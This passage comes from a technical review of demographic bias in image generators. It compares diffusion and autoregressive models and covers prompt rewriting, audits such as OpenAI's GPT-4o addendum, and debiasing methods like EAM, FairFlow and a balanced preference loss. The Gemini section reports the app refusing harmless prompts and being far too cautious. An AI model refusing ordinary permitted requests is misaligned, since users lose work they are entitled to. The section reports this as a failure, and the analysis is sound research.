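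Nobody appears to have published the demographic mix of people in a purely autoregressive model's images before and after preference tuning. The nearest evidence is Song and colleagues' work on Janus-Pro, whose token choices became less random after tuning. The same reward model could score images from autoregressive and diffusion models, so a direct comparison would be simple to set up.

### Rewriting the prompt

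In ChatGPT, GPT-4 expanded a short request such as "a portrait of a veterinarian" into a detailed description and passed only that description to DALL-E 3. OpenAI found in early testing that the people in DALL-E 3's pictures were mostly White, young and female, so it changed GPT-4's instructions to make the descriptions of people more varied.

The Decoder published the text of those instructions, which told the language model to state descent and gender "for EACH person using direct terms" and not to give everyone in an occupation the same gender or race.

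A simple calculation shows how strongly this can act. If a rewriter adds a gender to a share a of the prompts, half of them "man" and half "woman", and the generator always obeys, the share of men is

$$a \times 50\% + (1 - a) \times d$$

where d is the generator's own default. With no rewriting, two generators with defaults of 95% and 80% men are 15 points apart. If the rewriter adds a gender to 80% of prompts, they produce 59% and 56% men. An audit of the finished products would find almost no difference between them, although neither generator had changed.

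Prompt rewriting can introduce errors. OpenAI reports that early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none, or gave human features to things that weren't human. A word meant for one person could also change how another looked. In a prompt about a violinist and a guitarist, describing the guitarist as Asian made the violinist look Asian too. The rewriter may also add new stereotypes.

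OpenAI compared several set-ups on an internal test of how well the rewritten prompts met its guidelines. The score rose from 60.8 to 64.0 with better instructions alone, and to 77.1 when a second language model checked and rewrote the prompt again. The company launched with the 64.0 version because the second step took extra time, so concern about delay partly determined how varied the people in DALL-E 3's pictures were.

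Rewriting can also make images match a user's intent less closely. The Decoder describes an experiment with 1,891 people in which automatic rewriting cut DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2 by nearly 58%. Rewriting also leaves depiction bias largely unchanged. A rewritten prompt can specify a woman mechanic, but the generator still determines whether the image shows her working on the engine or posing beside it.

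### The Gemini episode

In February 2024, Google added a feature to its Gemini app that generated images of people. Gizmodo (2024) reported that users soon obtained images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings. Users also complained that Gemini refused to draw White people. Google paused the feature about three weeks after launch.

According to Google's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), the tuning meant to make Gemini show a range of people did not account for requests that clearly should not show a range, and the model became far too cautious about harmless prompts. Google didn't say how much of this tuning was prompt rewriting and how much was further training. The underlying generator was Imagen 2, a diffusion model, but Google blamed the adjustments made for the app, not how Imagen 2 generates images.

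The error would have been just as easy to make with an autoregressive model, because a rule that adds varied descriptions to every prompt will also add them to "a German soldier in 1943" unless something checks the context.

### GPT-4o against DALL-E 3

The best-known comparison of an autoregressive product with a diffusion one comes from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), which covers the image generator that replaced DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT. The company calls the new generator autoregressive, although it may also have a diffusion decoder. Its prompts included "a happy person" and "a doctor", and it generated 20 images for each to see whether more than one group appeared. These are the results for prompts about one person:

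| | DALL-E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% |
| White people | 90% | 67% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% |
| Prompts that gave more than one gender | 35% | 46% |
| Prompts that gave more than one race | 52% | 85% |
| Gender entropy (0 = one group, 1 = even) | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Race entropy | 0.13 | 0.36 |

GPT-4o did better on every summary measure, and it improved much more on race than on gender. The share of images showing Black people rose from 0% to 19%, but the share showing East Asian people fell from 7% to 2%. For prompts about groups, such as three construction workers, the share of men fell from 61% to 56%.

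The entropy figures are less encouraging than the overall shares. If every prompt had produced 79% men, gender entropy would be 0.74. The reported 0.27 is about what a 95 to 5 split gives, so the typical prompt must have produced nearly all men or nearly all women. For 54% of the prompts, all 20 of GPT-4o's images showed the same gender.

How much of the change came from autoregression? The test can't say, because the two products also differ in at least four other ways:

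- GPT-4o's generator came out about 18 months later, and presumably learned from different images.
- DALL-E 3 received a rewritten prompt from a separate language model, while GPT-4o generates images inside the language model.
- Each product had its own later tuning.
- Some prompts never led ChatGPT to call DALL-E 3 at all, so OpenAI rescaled the percentages.

OpenAI also ran the test on its own products but did not publish the full prompt list. As a remedy, it planned to add more varied examples to post-training, which needs no new architecture.

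Results for DALL-E 3 depend heavily on the set-up. In 2023, OpenAI described the model's default as disproportionately female, but in the 2025 test, 86% of the individuals were men. OpenAI's description drew on requests from early users, while the test used a fixed set of prompts, and the rewriting instructions had changed in between.

The addendum also reports tests for the kind of mistake Gemini made, using prompts such as "the founding fathers" whose demographics are a matter of record. DALL-E 3 matched expectations 92% of the time and GPT-4o 97%, so GPT-4o's greater variety on open-ended prompts did not come with more historical errors.

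OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0, published in April 2026, covers safety filters and gives no demographic figures, so there is no official update to the comparison.

### Thirteen commercial models

Independent audits of finished products can show that two products differ, but not which part of the system causes the difference. They can still be evidence against a claim about architecture if products with the same type of architecture differ greatly.

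*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) is the broadest such audit. It used 75 gender-neutral prompts, 25 each for jobs that people associate with men, with women and with neither, and generated one image per prompt with each model. A language model classified whether the person in each image was a man, and its labels matched a human rater's on 96% of a sample of 140 images.

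| Type of job | Men in the images | Men in the US workforce | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male | 93.0% | 81.1% | +11.9 points |
| Not stereotyped | 68.3% | 49.8% | +18.5 points |
| Stereotypically female | 22.5% | 17.0% | +5.5 points |

Contreras concludes that the models amplify occupational stereotypes relative to labour data. The table supports this only for the male-dominated jobs. For the female-dominated jobs, the images showed a higher share of men than the workforce has, so they were slightly less stereotyped. A general skew towards men fits all three rows better. Without the training images, the audit can't measure bias amplification in the strict sense.

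Overall, the share of men ranged from 46.7% for Runway's Gen-4 to 73.3% for Recraft V3. For GPT Image 1, the developer version of GPT-4o's generator, it was 66.7%, between the shares for two sets of diffusion models, Google's Imagen 4 models (52.0–57.3%) and Black Forest Labs' FLUX1.1 [pro] models (69.3%).

Models from the same company had similar scores. Amazon's two were within 0.1 points of each other, Black Forest Labs' two had identical scores, Alibaba's two were 2.7 points apart, and Google's three were within 5.3 points. Scores across all companies spanned almost 27 points, and the diffusion models alone covered much of that range. Shared data or tuning would explain this pattern.

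An overall share of men near 50% doesn't make a model fair, however, because opposite stereotypes cancel out in a pooled count. The sample is also small, at most 75 images per model. Amazon's Titan model refused nine prompts, mostly about people in authority, which may have lowered its share of men.

### Default people in Gemini and GPT Image

*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* tested what two commercial systems draw when the prompt names no job. In early 2026 its author, Roberto Balestri, generated 400 images from each of four prompts, such as "a person, photorealistic", with Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5. More than 96% of the people in both systems' images looked White. Gemini drew mostly women, and GPT drew mostly men, with lighter skin.

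Comparing this result with OpenAI's figure of 67% White for GPT-4o doesn't show that the newer model had become worse, because Balestri used different prompts and a different classifier, and reached the model through a developer interface instead of ChatGPT. The opposite gender skews can't be attributed to architecture either, since Google has not disclosed how its model works and the study treats both systems as black boxes.

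### Eight diffusion models on one benchmark

BiasIG, the benchmark from Luo and colleagues, is much larger, with 47,040 prompts and eight images for each. It compares the mix of sexes, races and ages with real-world statistics, using the angle between the two sets of proportions p and q:

$$S = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{p \cdot q}{\|p\|\,\|q\|} + 1\right)$$

The eight models scored between 82.4 and 89.3 on a scale that runs from 50 to 100. The scale is very lenient, so a biased model can still score high. A model that draws only men gets 85.4 for a job that is half female and 98.5 for one that is 80% male.

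All eight models use diffusion, so BiasIG can't compare architectures, but it allows a rough test of later training with the architecture held fixed. SDXL scored 89.3, while three faster versions distilled from it scored 87.8, 86.9 and 85.8, meaning they were further from the real-world figures. These lower scores are consistent with distillation making the effects of guidance permanent, but the score combines three attributes, and the fast versions differ from SDXL in other ways too.

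### Photos, storyboards and comics

A single portrait leaves little room for stereotypes about behaviour. Park, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation*, used 140 prompts in English and Korean that describe two people without specifying which of them did something. A prompt might mention a truck driver and an optometrist, one of whom failed to help. They labelled each image as consistent with the stereotype, contrary to it or neutral.

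Across four OpenAI and Google models, 25.9% of photos followed the stereotype. The figure was 9.6 percentage points higher for storyboards and 18.2 points higher for four-panel comics. Korean prompts gave biased results more often than English ones, by 7.2 points on average.

Much of the increase in stereotyped images comes from comics telling a story, which leaves fewer images neutral. About 62% of the photos were neutral, compared with 18% of the comics. Images that went against the stereotype therefore also became more common, rising from about 12% of the photos to 38% of the comics. Among the images that weren't neutral, roughly 69% of the photos followed the stereotype, compared with only 54% of the comics. Stereotypes are more frequent and more visible in comics, but these figures don't show that the models favour them more strongly.

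The pictures did differ in ways that a count would miss. When the truck driver failed to help, the story showed confusion or incompetence, but when the optometrist failed to help, the excuse was a busy schedule.

Two open diffusion models, FLUX.1-dev and SDXL, had bias rates near zero, and 93.6% of their images counted as neutral. But they mostly failed to draw the scene, often leaving out the details that would have made a stereotype visible, so their low rates are not evidence that diffusion models are fairer.

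## Methods for reducing bias in each kind of model

Some methods for reducing bias are specific to one kind of model because they act on something the other lacks, such as a diffusion model's noise estimate or an autoregressive model's token probabilities. Methods that act on prompts, training images or finished pictures can be used with both.

| Remedy | What it acts on | Diffusion | Autoregressive |
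|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The user's text | Yes | Yes |
| Balanced training images | The data | Yes | Yes |
| Rewards for a balanced batch | Finished pictures | Yes | Yes, in principle |
| Averaging early predictions | Noise or velocity estimates | Yes | No direct counterpart |
| Steering or editing chosen layers | Internal activations | Yes | Yes, by other methods |
| Balanced preference loss | The probability of a whole picture | Only approximately | Yes |

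### Training a diffusion model towards a target

Shen and colleagues treated fairness as a matter of matching proportions, and many later methods compare themselves with theirs. Suppose a developer wants an even split, and a batch of ten pictures of CEOs shows nine men and one woman. Training then goes as follows:

1. A classifier estimates the probability that each face shows a man or a woman.
2. Software finds the smallest change that would bring the batch to the target. Here it would pick roughly four of the nine men, those with the highest estimated probability of being women.
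3. Each picture gets a target gender, and the loss measures how far the classifier's estimate is from it. Pictures with an uncertain target don't count.
4. The gradient of the loss passes back through the denoising steps and adjusts the model.

Only step 4 is specific to diffusion. In a test, the exact gradient grew very large and erratic as it passed back through the denoising steps, and the loss had not fallen after 1,000 iterations. The researchers therefore used an adjusted gradient. They also added penalties for unrealistic faces and for drifting away from the picture that the original model would have made from the same noise. Training only the text encoder gave the best balance between lower bias and image quality. Even adding five learned tokens before the prompt reduced gender bias considerably.

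An autoregressive model can't pass a gradient back in this way, because drawing a token from a codebook is a discrete choice. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it needs only a score for each finished picture. But a single picture can't show whether a model is fair, so the score has to depend on the rest of the batch. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* treats each category of perceived race and gender as a target for the whole set of images. *HoloFair* (2026) tunes Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a related method, Fair-GRPO, and shows more evenly mixed pictures for prompts such as "a poor person". GRPO methods also exist for autoregressive models, so this kind of training should carry over to them fairly easily.

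### Averaging "man" and "woman" in the early steps

Early Attribute Marginalization (EAM), the remedy that Chakraborty and colleagues propose for the depiction bias in their POSE audit, needs no training. For the first K steps, the sampler follows the average of the predictions for a man and a woman in the job, and after that it follows the user's prompt alone:

$$v_i = \begin{cases} \tfrac12\, v(x_i, c_{\text{man}}) + \tfrac12\, v(x_i, c_{\text{woman}}) & i \le K \\ v(x_i, c_{\text{requested}}) & i > K \end{cases}$$

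Each prediction moves the noisy image towards pictures that are more probable under its prompt. Leaving guidance aside, the average moves it towards pictures with a high value of

$$\sqrt{p(x\mid c_{\text{man}})\;p(x\mid c_{\text{woman}})}$$

This is large only if both probabilities are reasonably large, so the early steps produce a layout that suits either person. The method has to average predictions. When the researchers averaged the text embeddings in FLUX.1-dev instead, only 84% of the pictures kept the requested gender.

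| Model | Averaged steps | Structure gap, before and after | Job-specific gap left | Requested gender kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 20 of 50 | 0.42 → 0.03 | 38% | 95.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 10 of 28 | 0.61 → 0.02 | 28% | 99.9% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 6 of 28 | 0.56 → 0.12 | 42% | 98.6% |
| PixArt-Σ | 8 of 20 | 0.83 → 0.14 | 40% | 100.0% |

The structure gap fell by 79–97%, but this overstates the improvement because the score adds up signed differences, so opposite ones cancel out. For example, Fair Diffusion, an older method, cut the gap in Stable Diffusion 2.0 to 0.02 while making the individual differences 29% larger in total. The fourth column ignores the direction of each difference. By that measure, EAM removed 58–72% of what the job adds to the gap, which is still the best result of any practical method in the comparison.

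The age gap between women and men fell by 29–40%, but the gaps in expression and clothing, which form later in the process, fell by only 13–28%. Generation with this method takes about 1.2 times as much computation. The researchers call the method architecture-agnostic, but they tested it only on diffusion models, with U-Net and transformer networks. They didn't design it to change who appears when the prompt is neutral.

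### Steering a few layers of a diffusion transformer

Methods for reducing bias can also depend on the network inside a diffusion model. Many earlier methods edit the U-Net's cross-attention or its narrowest layer, but the MM-DiT transformers in FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 have neither. *FAIRFLOW* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for these transformers that works on neutral prompts.

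They first looked for layers with a strong influence on gender and race. They generated two pictures from the same noise, for example of a male and a female doctor, and copied one layer's image features from the second run into the first. If the first picture then came out looking much more like the second, the layer mattered. Four layers stood out in FLUX.1-dev and six in Stable Diffusion 3. For each of these layers, the researchers trained a vector c that shifts the features h towards those of the other group. During the early part of generation, the sampler adds the vector with strength α and rescales the result to its original length:

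$$\hat h = h + \alpha c, \qquad \tilde h = \frac{\|h\|}{\|\hat h\|}\,\hat h$$

An operator sets the mix by choosing how often to apply each group's vector. The fairness score below is 1 for an even mix and 0 if only one group appears. For gender, the score equals 1 minus the representation disparity.

| Attribute | FLUX.1-dev, before and after | Stable Diffusion 3, before and after |
|---|---|---|
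| Gender | 0.084 → 0.600 | 0.113 → 0.597 |
| Race | 0.164 → 0.489 | 0.176 → 0.656 |
| Both together | 0.135 → 0.556 | 0.156 → 0.494 |

These gains may be closer to the maximum than they look, because the test used only six images per prompt. If the score is an average over prompts, a model with perfectly even odds would score only about 0.69 for gender. The method added 0.056 seconds per image on Stable Diffusion 3, compared with 6 seconds for Fair Diffusion.

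The evidence for the special role of the chosen layers is weaker. Steering randomly chosen layers of Stable Diffusion 3 raised the gender score to 0.430, about two thirds of the full improvement. Chen and colleagues also found that the internal representation of a neutral prompt drifts towards the stereotyped version during generation, which they describe as a loop in which text and image reinforce each other's bias. But the representation would drift in the same way if it only reflected the stereotyped image already forming.

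Other work also indicates that a correction has to come early. In *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization*, Kim, Kim and Baik (2026) adjust the text embedding while the picture forms. This cut a gender imbalance score for Stable Diffusion 2.1 from 0.85 to 0.26 on six professions. Adjustments in the later steps mainly changed local details.

### The balanced preference loss for VILA-U

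Liu and colleagues developed a method for reducing bias in unified models that generate image tokens one after another. They used FLUX.1-dev to generate pictures of people from six groups (male, female, White, Black, Asian and Indian) for 1,000 job prompts, then paired the pictures with neutral wording such as "a photo of a nurse". They trained VILA-U in two stages, first to predict the tokens of these pictures in the usual way and then with a new loss.

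Take two training pictures for the same neutral prompt, one of a man (y_m) and one of a woman (y_w). The loss compares the odds that the model would generate each:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{p(y_m)\,/\,(1-p(y_m))}{p(y_w)\,/\,(1-p(y_w))}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{bal}} = \log\left[1 + \left(\sigma(\log \text{OR}) - \tfrac12\right)^2\right]$$

The function σ converts the odds ratio (OR) to OR/(1 + OR), which lies between 0 and 1. If the two pictures are equally likely, the value is ½ and the loss is zero. If the man's odds are four times the woman's, the value is 0.8 and the loss is 0.086. For race, the loss is the sum over pairs of groups.

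The formula uses the probability of a complete picture, which a diffusion model can only approximate. The loss also balances the probabilities of individual pictures rather than the shares of men and women counted in an audit. For example, if a model can depict a job with eight different pictures of men and two of women, making all ten equally likely gives 80% men.

These are the representation disparities for VILA-U (maximum 1 for gender and 0.5 for race), with the target attribute named in each heading:

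| Method | Target gender: gender | Target gender: race | Target race: gender | Target race: race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| Prompt that asks for diversity | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Training to recognise the groups | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| Fine-tuning on balanced pictures | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| The same, plus the balanced loss | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.26 |

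Fine-tuning on balanced pictures produced nearly all of the reduction in disparity. The added loss lowered gender disparity by another 0.02 but left race disparity 0.03 higher than plain fine-tuning did, and differences this small could be chance. Correcting one attribute did little for the other. When gender was the target, race disparity stayed at about its maximum. When the researchers targeted both at once, the full method left disparities of 0.52 for gender and 0.26 for race, so gender disparity fell much less than when gender was the only target.

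Training a unified model to recognise people's gender and race barely changed the gender mix of the people it generated. Fine-tuning also reduced gender disparity in TokenFlow, another unified model, from 0.84 to 0.55.

The balanced pictures came from FLUX.1-dev, which has its own depiction bias. VILA-U may therefore have learned to generate women more often but also to depict them as less active, and a count of men and women would not show the second change.

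### Newer methods for token-based models

Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attribute-Centric Fairness*, present OmniDebias, which they tested on Janus-Pro and the hybrid model Bagel. It starts from a simple comparison. If a model had no occupational stereotypes, the change in its activations from "male CEO" to "female CEO" would be the same as the change from "male nurse" to "female nurse". In Janus, such changes pointed about 30 degrees away from their average direction. The researchers treat these deviations as bias, remove the part that reflects the meaning of the job itself, and look for directions shared across gender, race and age. If the columns of Φ are those directions, they edit each layer's weights W once:

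$$W \leftarrow (I - \Phi\Phi^\top)\,W$$

The layer can then no longer produce any output along those directions. A second version fine-tunes the model with a penalty on those directions. Lin and colleagues report that both versions improved fairness, including for socioeconomic status, which they had not used to extract the directions. However, the method has no setting for the final proportions. It also keeps the average direction, so a model that draws men for every job might well continue to do so.

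Research on concept erasure, which aims to stop models from generating unsafe content, offers other tools. For next-scale models, *ScaleErasure* (2026) runs the model twice more, once with the unsafe concept and once with a safe one, and shifts the most relevant token scores away from the unsafe concept and towards the safe one. Replacing the two concepts with "male nurse" and "female nurse" could turn this into a fairness method. One obstacle the paper describes is that each token at the coarse scales covers a large part of the picture, so it mixes unsafe and harmless content.

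*Obliviate* (2026) adds that a method for next-scale models doesn't suit the many unified models that generate tokens in spatial order. *Uni-AdaVD* (2026) looks for a shared approach based on attention, which brings the prompt into U-Nets, diffusion transformers and autoregressive models.

### Why early averaging doesn't carry over directly

EAM depends on diffusion predicting the whole picture at every step and settling the layout early, while the details are still open. In a raster-order model, the first tokens produce the top rows of the picture, which the model cannot revise later. Averaging during those first tokens would give the pictures of the man and the woman the same ceiling and perhaps the same hair, but the model would then generate their hands and tools from the requested prompt alone.

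Token numbers can't be averaged either, since the number halfway between two codebook entries may stand for something unrelated. Probabilities can. Stirling, Willcocks and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Image Generation with Composed Parallel Token Prediction*, combine several prompts by adding weighted log-probabilities at each step. If "man" and "woman" each get a weight of one half, the term for the empty prompt cancels and their formula becomes

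$$p(z_i) \propto \sqrt{p(z_i \mid z_{<i}, c_{\text{man}})\;p(z_i \mid z_{<i}, c_{\text{woman}})}$$

This is the same compromise as in EAM, applied to one token at a time. Suppose one token has a probability of 80% under the prompt for a man and 5% under the prompt for a woman, another has the reverse, and a third has 15% under both. The rule gives the first two 36% each and raises the third to 27%. This favours tokens that are similarly likely under both prompts, but the model can still draw a token typical of one gender, which will then influence every later token.

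The closest equivalent to EAM would be a next-scale model that uses this rule for its first scales and the requested prompt for the rest. But the window for applying the rule may be very short, because such models settle most of the main content in the first two of ten scales. The requested gender could also be lost along with the stereotype. Results with FLUX.1-dev are encouraging, because EAM kept the requested gender in nearly every picture even though layout and gender also appear together in that model.

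Stirling and colleagues tested their rule on masked prediction, with simple shapes and faces, and did not study bias. Nobody seems to have tried it against depiction bias. In a hybrid such as GLM-Image, the rule would have to act on the autoregressive planner, because the tokens fix the layout before the diffusion decoder receives it.

### Prompting and balanced images

A general request for diversity reduced VILA-U's gender disparity to 0.56 and TokenFlow's to 0.69. In the four diffusion models in the POSE audit, an added instruction removed only 14–18% of the job-specific depiction gap. These figures measure different things, but both suggest that much of the bias remains after a vague instruction.

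Naming a group in each prompt gives more control. In *Who Defines Fairness?*, Nizam and Davis (2026) use a language model to turn "a doctor" into versions that name different groups. If a group's target share of N pictures is q, about qN of the prompts name that group. They tested this on DALL-E 2 and three open diffusion models, and skin tones shifted in the intended direction. The method needs no access to the model's internals, so it would work just as well with an autoregressive generator that follows instructions reliably.

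Fine-tuning on balanced images works with both kinds of generator because both training objectives reward a model for copying the proportions in its data. A developer who wants 75% of the generated people to be young can use a fine-tuning set in which 75% of the people are young, though the output won't match exactly. VILA-U's remaining disparity of 0.27, for example, corresponds to an average split of about 64 to 36.

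### Which target?

Most methods let the operator choose the target proportion. d'Audiffret and colleagues compare 14 methods for debiasing diffusion models, including their own, and 12 of them accept any proportion. The balanced preference loss is less flexible because the ½ in its formula sets the target to equal proportions.

An even split between groups misrepresents jobs whose workforces are far from evenly split, while matching workforce statistics reproduces real-world exclusion in the pictures. Women are 2.9% of US electricians, so a user who asks a workforce-matched model for four pictures of electricians would get four men 89% of the time. For some prompts, such as "a smiling person", no statistics exist.

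Aiming for an even split and aiming for the workforce figure can require opposite corrections. Suppose men hold 70% of the positions in some job and appear in 60% of a model's pictures of it. A developer aiming for an even split would raise the share of women, while one aiming for the workforce figure would raise the share of men. Where the pictures exaggerate the workforce skew, as Contreras found for jobs associated with men, both developers would raise the share of women, the first by more.

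Nizam and Davis argue that no target is right for every purpose, and that a system should let users choose one, state it openly and report how closely the pictures match it. This is better than a hidden rule, but the system still needs a default because many people will never open the settings. Their experiments use worldwide statistics where the language model can find them and an even spread of skin tones where it can't. The statistics usually count race or ethnicity rather than skin tone, so even a system that meets such a target exactly may miss the intended range of skin tones.

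### What a correction can break

Stronger corrections tend to reduce image quality more. On Stable Diffusion 3, Fair Diffusion had the best gender score in Chen and colleagues' comparison (0.648), but it lowered the image-quality score from 0.749 to 0.484. FairFlow lowered it only to 0.739 when correcting gender alone, and to 0.670 when correcting gender and race together. VILA-U's score on another quality measure dropped from 0.84 to 0.77 after gender fine-tuning, with or without the balanced loss.

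Corrections can also change features they don't target. For example, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions* that two earlier methods, given the prompt "face of successful man with his house", changed the house as well as the man's race. In d'Audiffret and colleagues' test on face photographs, guidance towards a gender balance made every face centred and front-facing. They add a second guidance term to restore the variety.

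Prompts that already specify an attribute such as gender need particular care, because a user who asks for a male nurse doesn't want a correction towards women. Chen and colleagues tested FairFlow on unrelated captions and complex scenes, but not on prompts like this one. *EquiSteer* (2026), which steers cross-attention in diffusion models, uses a gate that takes account of whether the prompt already specifies the attribute. Even methods meant for such prompts can fail. The four models in the POSE audit produced the requested gender in only 76–82% of pictures when the sampler followed one fixed gender in the early steps and the requested one afterwards.

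When a picture contains several people, a single correction for the whole picture can balance a large batch while making the people within each picture more alike, for example by turning a group of women nurses into a group of men. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* avoids this by locating each person partway through denoising and steering each one separately. An equivalent method for a raster-order model would need each person's position before the model had generated them.
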